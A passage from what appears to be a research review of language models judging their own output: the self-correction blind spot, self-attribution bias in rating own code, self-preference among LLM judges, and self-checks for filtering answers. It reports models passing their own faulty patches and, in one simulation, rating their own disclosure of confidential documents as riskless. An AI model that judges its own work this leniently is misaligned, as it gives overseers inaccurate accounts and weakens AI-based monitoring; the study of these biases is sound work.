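Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. To find out whether the word acts through the conversational-role direction, Tsui measured how far it moved the models' activations along that direction. It moved them as much as steering with a multiple of 0.09 in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen, but steering needed a multiple of 2 or 3 to have a large effect. Judging by layer 13, "Wait" must therefore work mostly through some other mechanism. Tsui suggests that the models learned in pretraining that people often reconsider something after writing such words.

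"Wait" may work partly because a model is unlikely to end its turn on that word. The choice of word also matters. "But" and "However" keep the reply going too, yet they raised accuracy on word problems to only about 61%, compared with 80% for "Wait".

Every answer in the test is wrong, so the results do not show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. About half of the trivial questions ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller, and a model can get these right just by switching to the other number.

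### Training on corrections

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples developers use to turn a model into an assistant. In the sets of ordinary examples the study examined, the median response contained no correction words such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two large sets generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

To test the explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 written reasoning traces that included corrections. The blind spot shrank by 76% on average. Accuracy after an error in the model's own turn rose from 13.6% to 61.9% on the trivial questions and from 1.9% to 36.3% on the word problems. More than 98% of the traces came from subjects other than mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than more mathematics. However, accuracy on errors in the user's turn fell by about 10 points on both sets, which also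 lowers the ratio and so accounts for part of the reduction.

The experiment shows that suitable training can remove most of the blind spot. It is weaker evidence that a lack of such training examples caused the blind spot, because training can fix a problem that has a different cause.

### A mathematical account that does not work

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a formal theory. They write *J<sub>t</sub>* for the matrix that describes how a small change in the model's internal state at one token affects its state at the next, token *t*, and multiply the matrices for all *T* tokens together:

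$$F_T = J_T \cdots J_2 \, J_1$$

The spectral radius ρ of this product is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. When the product is applied repeatedly, disturbances die away if ρ is below 1, and some grow if ρ is above 1. According to the central theorem, a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because its own errors then grow until they distort its judgment.

Petrova and Vejsiu's theory misdescribes both the network and the experiment. It treats the residual stream as a sum that runs from one token to the next, but the stream runs from layer to layer at a single token. Their proof also treats an error in the user's turn as a fixed token and the model's own error as a disturbance to its internal state. In the experiment they want to explain, a researcher inserted both errors as tokens. A single number for the network can't explain why the same tokens have different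 effects in different turns.

A second theorem gives the strength κ that a word such as "Wait" needs to trigger a correction:

$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

When ρ is 1 or more, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so any word with a positive effect would work in the models supposed to have the blind spot. The proof first derives the opposite inequality, that κ must be *smaller* than the right-hand side, and then reverses it without a valid argument. To reproduce the effect of "Wait", Petrova and Vejsiu use ρ = 0.95, a value for which their first theorem predicts no blind spot.

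The paper's experiments do not support its theory either. It reports an average blind spot of 64.5% across four models, the same figure Tsui found across 14, but its figures for the four are 64.2, 61.5, 9.8 and 7.4%, which average about 36%. It also counts a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as trained by reinforcement learning, although developers make such models by fine-tuning on written reasoning. The paper therefore gives no good reason to think that a spectral radius explains the blind spot.

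### Rating one's own code

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked for a rating in every condition, so a model could not simply stop. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on several tasks. In the one with the clearest measure of accuracy, a model wrote a patch, a small change to a program that fixes a reported fault, and rated how likely the patch was to be correct. The software project's own tests then established whether it worked. The researchers compared three formats:

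- Fresh context: the patch appears in the user's turn of a new conversation.
- Later turn: the patch appears in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- Same turn: the user asks for a patch and a rating together, and the model gives both in one reply.

When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh context, the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when GPT-5 rated the patches in a turn after the one in which it wrote them, and to 0.89 when it rated them in the same turn. The chance of ranking a faulty patch above a working one therefore rose from about 1% to 8% and 11%, respectively. A uniform rise in the ratings would not have changed the AUROC, but GPT-5 became more lenient mainly towards the patches that failed.

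GPT-5 recognised nearly all of the faulty patches as faulty when they were in the user's turn, so the low scores do not reflect a lack of knowledge. The scores are also a better measure of self-evaluation than the blind spot, because the model was judging patches it had written itself.

The bias was much weaker when a model rated another model's work. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both formats that imply the judge wrote the code. This comparison alone could reflect a difference between the two judges, but Khullar and colleagues also tested many combinations of writer and judge, and ratings shifted most when the two were the same model. A developer who tests a judge on a fixed collection of other models' code could therefore miss most of the bias.

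The pattern has exceptions. Several models rated actions in computer-use scenarios as less risky when the actions appeared to be their own, even though the models had not generated the scenarios. For essays by other authors, the direction of the shift varied between models.

In one simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the same disclosure appeared as its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. The obvious remedy is to move the text to a new conversation, and *Cross-Context Review* (2026) bases a checking method on this. The section on quality control takes up the practical questions this raises.

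### Own text and own turn

The bias depends on both who wrote the text and whose turn it appears in, so a model must be sensitive to each. *From Simulation to Enaction* varies them separately. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read answers to the same 20 prompts from itself and four other models. Each answer appeared in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or without any turn markers. The model was less uncertain when reading its own text, as described earlier, and separately less uncertain when the text was in the assistant's turn. Its uncertainty was lowest when both conditions held. Before assistant training, the model showed almost no effect of authorship and only a small effect of formatting.

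Checkpoints of another model, OLMo-3 32B, show that it became sensitive to its own text in two stages of training. After fine-tuning on example responses, the model was less uncertain about its own text only when that text appeared in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between responses then extended the effect to the user's turn.

Khullar and colleagues also found the most lenient ratings when a model's own text appeared in its own turn, but nobody has shown that lower uncertainty causes higher ratings. Most of the circuit studies in earlier sections put the text to be judged in a prompt, so they may have traced the computation under conditions more favourable to critique. The circuits could be less active, or have less influence, when the text is in the model's own turn.

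### Does reasoning remove the problem?

Tsui found little or no blind spot in most reasoning models. The Qwen3 models give the clearest comparison, because the same weights can run with or without written reasoning. After an error in its own turn, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time without reasoning and 89.4% with it. Adding "Wait" raised the rate without reasoning to 79.3%. Some reasoning models did slightly better with errors in their own turn than with errors in the user's.

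Khullar and colleagues found that reasoning did not remove self-attribution bias. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different amounts of hidden reasoning before it rated how harmful its own code was, and the amount had no consistent effect on the bias.

These results are compatible because the first study counted a model as recovering if it ended with the right answer, while the second had it rate a finished piece of work. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that a model's rates of detecting and correcting errors can differ widely. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of errors but corrected only 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. A model can correct an answer by solving the problem again, without judging its first attempt.

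Timing is another likely reason. A reasoning model that encounters an error in its own turn can keep working before it settles on an answer, and its training rewarded or demonstrated doing this. A model that rates its own code has already delivered the code, and thinking longer before rating it may not undo the effect of having delivered it.

The errors also came from different sources. Tsui planted them, while self-attribution bias is strongest for work the model has just produced. A reasoning model could be good at catching planted errors and still be lenient towards its own. The evidence on ratings comes from one model and one task, so it doesn't establish that reasoning never helps. But Kumaran and colleagues found a related bias in OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which was more likely to keep its first answer when that answer was visible. The best test would have the same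 reasoning model rate and correct its own errors, with the errors shown in its own turn and in a fresh context.

### When does stated authorship matter?

Khullar and colleagues also tested whether telling a model who wrote a patch changes its rating. In a fresh context, they described the same insecure patches as the judge's own work, as another model's work, or without naming an author. A judge's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale across the three conditions. Placing a model's own patch in its own turn had a much larger effect.

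Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that labels do affect models' judgments. Their ten judges included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model first chose 20 story ingredients from 200 prepared sentences, so that its writing style could not show in its selections. The judges scored the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. For each judge, the researchers then paired selections of its own with other models' selections that it had scored almost equally. They showed every selection under both "your own selection" and "another language model", so each label was false half of the time.

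The label "your own selection" raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with labelling the selection as another model's, and all ten judges shifted in that direction. The label had the same effect whether it was true or false. Scores also did not depend on the true source, but the pairing already made that likely. Compared with scores without a label, six judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for selections labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for those labelled as another model's.

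The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the label raised the overall score by 0.196 on a scale from 1 to 10, or about 2% of the range. Khullar and colleagues regard differences of up to half a point on a ten-point scale as small, so the differences they dismiss could include an effect of about this size. Chae and colleagues ran 4,800 evaluations of the story selections alone, enough to detect a modest effect reliably.

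The task probably matters as well. An insecure patch contains a definite flaw, but there is no correct set of story ingredients, so a judge has little evidence to weigh against the label. Research proposals labelled as the judge's own got higher scores for novelty but slightly lower ones for feasibility, so the label doesn't make a judge more lenient on every criterion. Chae and colleagues did not test any task with checkable answers.

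Attribution can also affect answers to questions of fact. In the main experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, then received advice and gave a final answer. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the researchers described the first answer as a different model's, the rates were 31.3% when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible, so showing it no longer made Gemma less likely to switch.

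This effect of stated authorship is far larger than in either study of ratings. One possible reason is that Gemma got only about three quarters of the latitude questions right, and a model that is unsure may rely more on who gave an answer. Another is that Gemma had just answered the question, and the statement about authorship removed the bias created by seeing its own answer. Khullar and colleagues varied the stated author in a fresh context, where there was little bias to remove. Researchers could separate these explanations by leaving a model's own code in its own turn, telling the model that someone else wrote it, and checking whether its ratings become as accurate as they are in a new conversation.

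## Whether models favour their own answers

The experiments on self-attribution bias and authorship labels kept a text fixed and changed who seemed to have written it. Developers more often have a model compare its own answer with another model's, with no names attached, for example to rank models or select training data. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs in such comparisons more than their quality warrants. Chae and colleagues consider it especially worrying among judges' known biases because it can directly compromise an evaluation. It is also harder to measure than the effect of a label, because the two texts differ and the judge's own may be better.

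### Deserved and undeserved preference

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the two with an outside standard, such as an answer key, that settles which answer is better. Let Acc be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. LSP, for legitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is better. ILSP, for illegitimate self-preference, is the same probability when its answer is worse. The judge's bias is its overall rate of voting for itself minus Acc, which works out as

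$$\text{Bias} = \underbrace{(1-\text{Acc})\cdot\text{ILSP}}_{\text{unearned credit}} \;-\; \underbrace{\text{Acc}\cdot(1-\text{LSP})}_{\text{unrecognised merit}}$$

Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 70 of 100 comparisons. The judge chooses its own answer in 63 of those 70 and in 15 of the other 30. It therefore chooses its own answer 78 times, although that answer is better only 70 times, so its bias is 0.08. This is the 0.15 of comparisons where it wrongly chose its own answer minus the 0.07 where it wrongly rejected it. If it had chosen only 55 of its 70 better answers, its bias would be zero, yet it would still have chosen its own answer in half of the 30 comparisons where that answer was worse. Researchers therefore concentrate on ILSP.

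But a high ILSP does not prove favouritism either. A judge that guesses because it can't tell which of two answers is better will choose its own answer half of the time when that answer is worse, and it would choose a worse answer from any other source just as often.

### Recognition and familiarity

Two 2024 papers offer different explanations of self-preference. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that the better a model was at recognising its own news summaries, the more it favoured them. This suggested that judges identify their own work and then reward it. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri pointed instead to perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model. Judges gave low-perplexity answers higher ratings than people did, and a model's own writing usually has low perplexity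 for that model. A judge that prefers low-perplexity text would favour its own answers without recognising them, and would also favour similar answers from other models.

Early tests of self-preference did not independently check whether the judge's own text was better, so a fair verdict could look like bias.

### Do strong models deserve their own votes?

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems, factual multiple-choice questions and short Python programs, all of which have checkable answers. Eleven open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters compared their own answers with those of seven other models, judging each pair in both orders.

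Models that did better on a task also chose their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82. They also judged more accurately in pairs where only one answer was right, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between task accuracy and judging accuracy. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in such a pair on mathematics, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that most self-preference in strong models is legitimate.

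The 96.6% is less reassuring than it looks, because a strong model compared mostly with weaker ones has the right answer in most of these pairs, and so would usually be right even if it always voted for itself.

When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own wrong answer against another model's right one, it still preferred its own in 86% of pairs on mathematics and 73% on factual questions. Stronger models generally did this more often than weaker ones on these two tasks. Chen and colleagues compare these figures with how often the model chose its own answer across all pairs, which was 55% and 52%. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because the full set includes pairs where both answers were right and a tie was reasonable.

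Strong models may defend their mistakes because they favour their own answers. Another possible reason is that they fail mainly on hard problems and make the same mistake again when they rework the problem to judge the answers. A model would then reject the right answer no matter who wrote the wrong one.

### Swapping in another model's mistake

Roytburg and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question. The better answer on the other side stayed the same. For each question, they measure

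$$\text{excess} = P(\text{vote for own worse answer}) - P(\text{vote for substitute})$$

where each *P* is the judge's probability of choosing that answer over the better one. A judge that is merely bad at evaluating the question should vote for both wrong answers equally often, which gives a difference of zero. The researchers call this control the evaluator quality baseline. They applied it to reruns of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On tasks without an answer key, such as translation, other language models decided which answer was better.

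The table gives some of the results. The last column is the votes for the judge's own answer minus the votes for the substitute, which is the excess that remains after the control.

| Judge and task | Votes for own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
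| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, mathematics | 40.8% | 42.4% | −1.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual questions | 33.9% | 39.8% | −5.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, following instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, truthfulness | 28.9% | 16.6% | +12.3 |
| GPT-4, one-sentence news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

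The bias depends on the task as much as on the model. Gemma-2-9B showed no excess on mathematics, factual questions or code, but a clear excess on following instructions, translation and truthfulness. Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own mistakes on all three checkable tasks, although the mathematics figure comes from only 20 wrong answers. The early result on news summaries did not hold once the control was applied. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 points more often than for their own. Across all 54 combinations of judge and task, the excess was significantly above zero in 28 and zero or negative in 21.

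In Roytburg and colleagues' results, the excess that survives the control is on average 89.6% smaller than the original rate of votes for the judge's own worse answer, across the 50 combinations other than news summaries. With the summaries included, the average reduction is 93.5%. They use the 89.6% figure to summarise their results and correctly describe it in their introduction as the bias that disappears, although their abstract seems to describe it as the bias that remains.

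Even on this reading, the figure understates self-preference. A negative excess counts as a reduction of more than 100%, which offsets cases where the bias remains. Capping every reduction at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. More importantly, the original rate includes all the times an imperfect judge would choose a worse answer anyway, so the control was bound to remove most of it. The control removed 63% of Qwen2.5-72B's original rate on mathematics, but the remaining excess of 20 points is enough to distort a ranking.

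Two wrong answers may also differ in how convincing they are, so as a check the researchers used only substitutes that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over the three checkable tasks, Qwen2.5-72B's excess fell from about 13 points to 8, which suggests that some of its preference was for the answer itself, as would happen if it repeated its mistake when judging. Llama-3.3-70B's excess rose from 4 points to 13, so repeated mistakes do not explain that model's preference.

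The researchers also found that judges were about equally uncertain when voting on their own answer and on a substitute. They take this as a sign that favouritism does not drive most of the votes. But entropy, their measure of uncertainty, is the same whether a judge has a 40% or a 60% chance of voting for an answer, so it can miss a shift towards the judge's own answer.

### Objective criteria do not remove the bias

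Precise criteria might leave a judge less room for favouritism. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 judges give yes/no verdicts on criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a particular test. They measured how often each judge wrongly passed an answer on a criterion that the answer had failed. They divided the judge's rate for its own answers by its average rate for answers from other model families, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table shows results for code.

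| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

On instructions such as "no commas", most ratios were only slightly above 1, and the researchers count just two as statistically significant. Judges favoured their own answers more when choosing between two answers than when checking one answer against criteria.

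GPT-5 rarely wrote failing code, and its failures may have been subtler than those of weaker models. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one comparable model had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own faulty code as the other model's, depending on the model. Using the same tests holds their difficulty constant, but GPT-5's errors may still have been harder to spot.

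Other results from the study suggest that much of GPT-5's ratio has causes other than authorship. GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, was more lenient towards GPT-5's failing code (a ratio of 9.0) than towards its own (6.0). A majority vote of five judges from different families, only one of them GPT-5, was still four times as likely to pass GPT-5's failing code as failing code from unrelated models. Some of GPT-5's failures must therefore have been hard for other judges to spot too.

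The researchers also tested the two explanations from 2024 on nine open models. If familiarity explained the bias, the bias should disappear when a judge's own answers and other models' answers have similar perplexity for that judge. Among the answers with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48 on code and 1.03 on medical advice, but 0.94 on following instructions. Few of the judges' own answers had high perplexity, so the test provides little evidence about less familiar text.

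Recognition fitted the results better. When a judge correctly identified its own code, the ratio was 1.88. When it did not, the ratio was 0.72, so it was stricter with that code than with other models' code. The difference was smaller for medical advice (1.01 against 0.78) and unclear for instruction following (1.16 against 1.09). But recognition may not be the cause. If a program seems convincing, a judge may be more likely both to pass it and to label it as its own. Evidence that judges also favour other models' programs when they mistake them for their own would help to separate these explanations.

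On medical advice, where the criteria are less objective, six of the 12 judges favoured themselves and four were harder on themselves than on unrelated models. GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 extra points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9, after adjustment for each judge's general leniency. The study compared each judge with a majority vote of five of the 12 judges, so it probably understates the bias.

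### Hiding the names

A more recent medical study tested newer models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them. The researchers compared the rank that a judge gave its own answer with the average rank from the other seven judges:

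$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

Here *r<sub>kqj</sub>* is the rank that judge *k* gives model *j*'s answer to question *q*, with 1 as the best. Every judge ranks the same answers, so a model isn't counted as favouring itself just because its answers deserve high ranks.

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges ranked them, by 1.22 positions on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias (2.94 positions) and Qwen 3.8 27B the smallest (0.32). Qwen would have looked unbiased on a simple count of wins, because it ranked its own answer above a competitor's only 18.8% of the time. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competitors' answers, but the other judges also ranked them about second on average, so its bias of 0.97 positions is close to the largest it could have had.

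When Ansari and colleagues revealed the models' names on 200 of the questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. Hiding the names therefore doesn't stop judges from favouring their own answers. Removing the list of grading criteria made no clear difference. The bias was about half as large in 200 simulated consultations with patients.

A model could produce these results without recognising its own writing. For example, a model that values thorough references in medical answers will tend to include them in its own answers and reward them in others'. It would then rank its own answers higher than the other seven judges do, because their preferences differ. Judges from the same family as a writer also ranked its answers higher, which fits this explanation, although the family average includes each model's rankings of its own answers. The study had no completed review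 by doctors, so it can't show whether a judge was wrong when it disagreed with the panel about its own answer.

Scores and ranks also gave conflicting results. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points out of 5 lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher. This can happen when a judge scores every answer strictly but still ranks its own near the top.

### Answers of equal quality

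In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paired answers that should be equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 prompts, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 out of 10. They counted how often a judge chose its own answer in both orderings of a pair, then subtracted how often it consistently chose an answer designated in advance when neither was its own.

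Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured other models and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%. Some of the 20 values mean little because the models could hardly judge quality. When two answers clearly differed in quality, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking picked the better one only slightly more than half the time.

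Subtracting the baseline that Yang and colleagues define does not remove a judge's general taste in style, although they say it does. The baseline includes every pair twice, once with each answer as the designated one. If a judge consistently prefers one answer, exactly one of the two entries counts, whatever the reason for the preference. The baseline therefore measures only how often the judge's verdicts are consistent. A judge that both likes and writes detailed lists would still appear to favour its own answers.

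The equal scores also reflect the opinions of GPT-5 and Gemini, which agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.66). Even so, the results show that self-preference is not universal. All eight judges in the medical study favoured their own answers, but nearly half of the models here did the opposite. The two studies used different models, prompts and measures, so a developer can't assume that one judge's result will hold on another task.

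### Does reasoning make a judge fairer?

Chen and colleagues found that judges preferred their own wrong answers less when they reasoned at length before the verdict. When Roytburg and colleagues had five ordinary models reason step by step, the effect varied with the task. On factual questions, four of the five voted for their own wrong answers more often than they did without reasoning. But the excess, meaning how much more often a model voted for its own wrong answers than for another model's, fell for all five. Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 23 points to 10. On mathematics, the excess rose for three of the five, and Qwen2.5-14B's rose from about −3 points to 18. The comparison is rough because the tests with and without reasoning had very different numbers of wrong answers.

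In the study of yes/no criteria, reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from about 1.0 to 1.6. The ratio can rise even if the judge makes fewer mistakes about its own answers, as long as its mistakes about other models' answers fall faster. Reasoning may therefore make a judge more accurate overall but more lenient towards itself relative to other models.

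Yang and colleagues had more success with a different procedure, in which the judge compared two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that did better on most of them won. This reduced bias by an average of 31.5% in four models that strongly favoured their own answers. More than half of the total reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%.

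### Looking for favouritism inside the model

If judges favour their own answers because they recognise them, the network must contain a signal for authorship. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, mentioned earlier, Ackerman and Nina Panickssery looked for this signal and found a direction connected with claims of authorship.

Shown one text at a time, Llama-3-8B-Instruct distinguished its own writing from human writing with 52 to 66% accuracy, performing better than chance on three of four sets of texts. The version without assistant training could not do this, which suggests that the model learns its own style during that training. Perplexity would have helped to distinguish the texts, but the model's answers barely correlated with it (0.16 at most).

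With all the texts trimmed to the same length, the model could still distinguish its own text from a person's, but it largely lost its ability to tell its output from that of other assistants. Self-preference usually concerns a choice between models, and a judge can't favour its own answer through recognition if it can't tell that answer from another model's. Larger models may be better at telling them apart.

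The researchers derived the direction only from pairs of texts for which the model had identified both authors correctly. Adding the direction in layers 14 to 16 could make the model answer that it had written any given text, and subtracting it could make the model deny it. The effect was fairly specific, since adding the direction at layer 16 did not make the model more likely to answer yes to an unrelated question, although subtracting it had a modest effect on that answer. The model also changed its answer about who had written a text when the researchers altered only the activations at the text itself, not those at the reply.

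This is good evidence that one small model represents authorship and uses that representation to answer questions about authorship. A researcher could test whether the same direction affects judgments of quality by removing it while the model judges its own and other models' wrong answers, then checking whether the excess votes for its own answers disappear.

None of the studies shows that models have a separate circuit for judging their own text, and a model could favour its own answers without one. It might repeat its original mistake when it checks an answer, or reward the style it writes in, while using the same components to judge all text. Recognising its own text would require an additional signal, but that signal could feed into the ordinary judging circuit.

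Researchers have also tried to remove self-preference by steering, which means altering a judge's activations while it judges. Pombal and colleagues cite one such study, *Breaking the Mirror* (Roytburg and others, 2025). A steering vector depends on the examples used to derive it, and later work with substitute answers shows that many of a judge's votes for its own worse answer are ordinary errors. A vector derived from such votes may make the judge choose its own answer less often without acting on the cause of favouritism. If steering worked as intended, the judge would vote for its own wrong answers only as often as for other models' wrong answers, and would vote for its own right answers as often as before.

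## Self-evaluation as quality control

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and then checks its own answers. If the check passes 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, 760 right answers and 120 wrong ones pass, so 86% of the passed answers are right. If the check passed only 20% of the wrong answers, 40 of them would pass, and 95% of the passed answers would be right.

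If *a* is the share of answers that are right, *t* the pass rate for right answers and *f* the pass rate for wrong ones, the share *p* of passed answers that are right follows from

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{t}{f}$$

Passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *t*/*f*, the pass rate for right answers divided by the pass rate for wrong ones. In the first example, *t* is already close to its limit, so passing every right answer would raise the 86% only to 87%, while halving *f* would double the odds. The check's value therefore depends mainly on how few wrong answers it passes. In the trivia experiment, Gemma passed 98% of right answers and 68% of wrong ones, so keeping only the answers it passed would raise accuracy from 75.5% to just under 82%.

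The accuracy of the verdicts can hide this. If a model is right 80% of the time and a check passes 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, the check's verdicts are correct 80% of the time. A check that passes everything is correct just as often, but only 80% of the answers it passes are right, compared with 94% for the first check. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures a checker by its verifier gain, *p* − *a*, which resembles the gap that Song and colleagues defined. The gain is about 6 points in the first example above and 15 in the second.

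The gain in accuracy also depends on what happens to rejected answers. If the developer withholds them, the remaining answers show the full gain. If the model instead retries until an answer passes, it can fix occasional slips but not errors caused by missing knowledge. Suppose it always answers 80% of questions correctly and always gets the other 20% wrong. Every question will eventually get an answer that passes, but accuracy will still be 80%.

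### Filtering answers

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested filtering with five open models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on school science (ARC-Challenge) and one designed to expose common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Phalod took the option with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's answer, then used the same model's P(True) for that answer as the self-check.

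A self-check requires a second pass through the model, so it is only worthwhile if it outperforms the confidence scores already available from the first pass. Phalod used two such scores, one based on the average log-probability per token and one on the total. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. "Coverage" is the largest share of questions the model could answer while keeping its error rate within the limit.

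| Confidence score | Science, AUROC | Science, coverage at 10% error | Misconceptions, AUROC | Misconceptions, coverage at 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.56 | 0.9% | 0.59 | 0.7% |
| Self-check | 0.89 | 46.3% | 0.67 | 0.9% |
| Total log-probability | 0.75 | 33.4% | 0.74 | 35.1% |

The self-check made filtering practical on science but was nearly useless on misconceptions, even when twice as much error was allowed. This is perhaps because a model that has learned a popular falsehood will also confirm it, but Phalod warns that the two sets differ in other ways, so this explanation is unproven. The comparison with the total log-probability is also imperfect. That score sometimes selects a different answer, so some of its advantage in coverage may come from better answers rather than better confidence.

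Phi-2 and the smaller Qwen model also gained on science compared with the average log-probability. TinyLlama and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained little or nothing, but they got only 28% of the science questions right, about what guessing among four options would give. The distilled model was trained to reason at length and had no chance to do so here, so its result is weak evidence about reasoning models. On misconceptions, TinyLlama's self-check had an AUROC of 0.36, meaning it tended to score its wrong answers higher than its right ones, so filtering by that score would have made the output worse. Rewording the check raised the smaller Qwen model's AUROC on misconceptions from 0.55 to 0.62.

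A self-check is therefore most likely to add information when the model can do the task, its errors are mostly slips, and its output probabilities are a poor guide to correctness. Lu and colleagues' results on nine sets of tasks fit this pattern. Checking helped more on mathematics, logic and Sudoku than on tasks that depend on recall, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. But when models checked their own answers, the gains were small on all the tasks.

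### Choosing among many samples

Selection requires less of a checker than filtering does. When a model writes many answers to one question, the checker only has to rank a correct answer first, without estimating how likely each one is to be correct. Differences in difficulty between questions cannot distort this ranking, because every answer is to the same question.

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem and judge the promising ones 50 times each. Before each verdict, the model rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, which makes gaps easier to spot. When the best solutions had nearly equal scores but different answers, the model compared them in pairs and looked for the point where they diverged.

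| Problems | One attempt | Most common answer of 200 | Highest-rated of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics contest) | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| MATH | 426 of 500 | 460 of 500 | 467 of 500 |
| LiveBench, mathematics | 104 of 200 | 118 of 200 | 135 of 200 |
| LiveBench, reasoning | 63 of 140 | 75 of 140 | 97 of 140 |

Much of the gain on MATH came from taking the most common answer, which requires no judging. Judging matters most when the right answer is rare. On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the wrong answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The model rated that solution 0.98, while the highest-rated wrong answer scored 0.76.

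A pass-or-fail check would probably not have singled out the correct solution. In a separate test on six AIME problems, the check passed 7% of wrong solutions, even after combining 20 verdicts on each. At that rate, about 14 of the 199 wrong solutions would have passed along with the correct one. Averaging many verdicts gave a score fine enough to separate them.

Only 11 of the 15 AIME problems had a correct solution among their 200, so no checker could have scored higher than 11. Judging all the solutions to one AIME problem cost about $650 at the prices of the time. Each figure in the table comes from a single run, so a difference of four contest problems could be partly due to luck.

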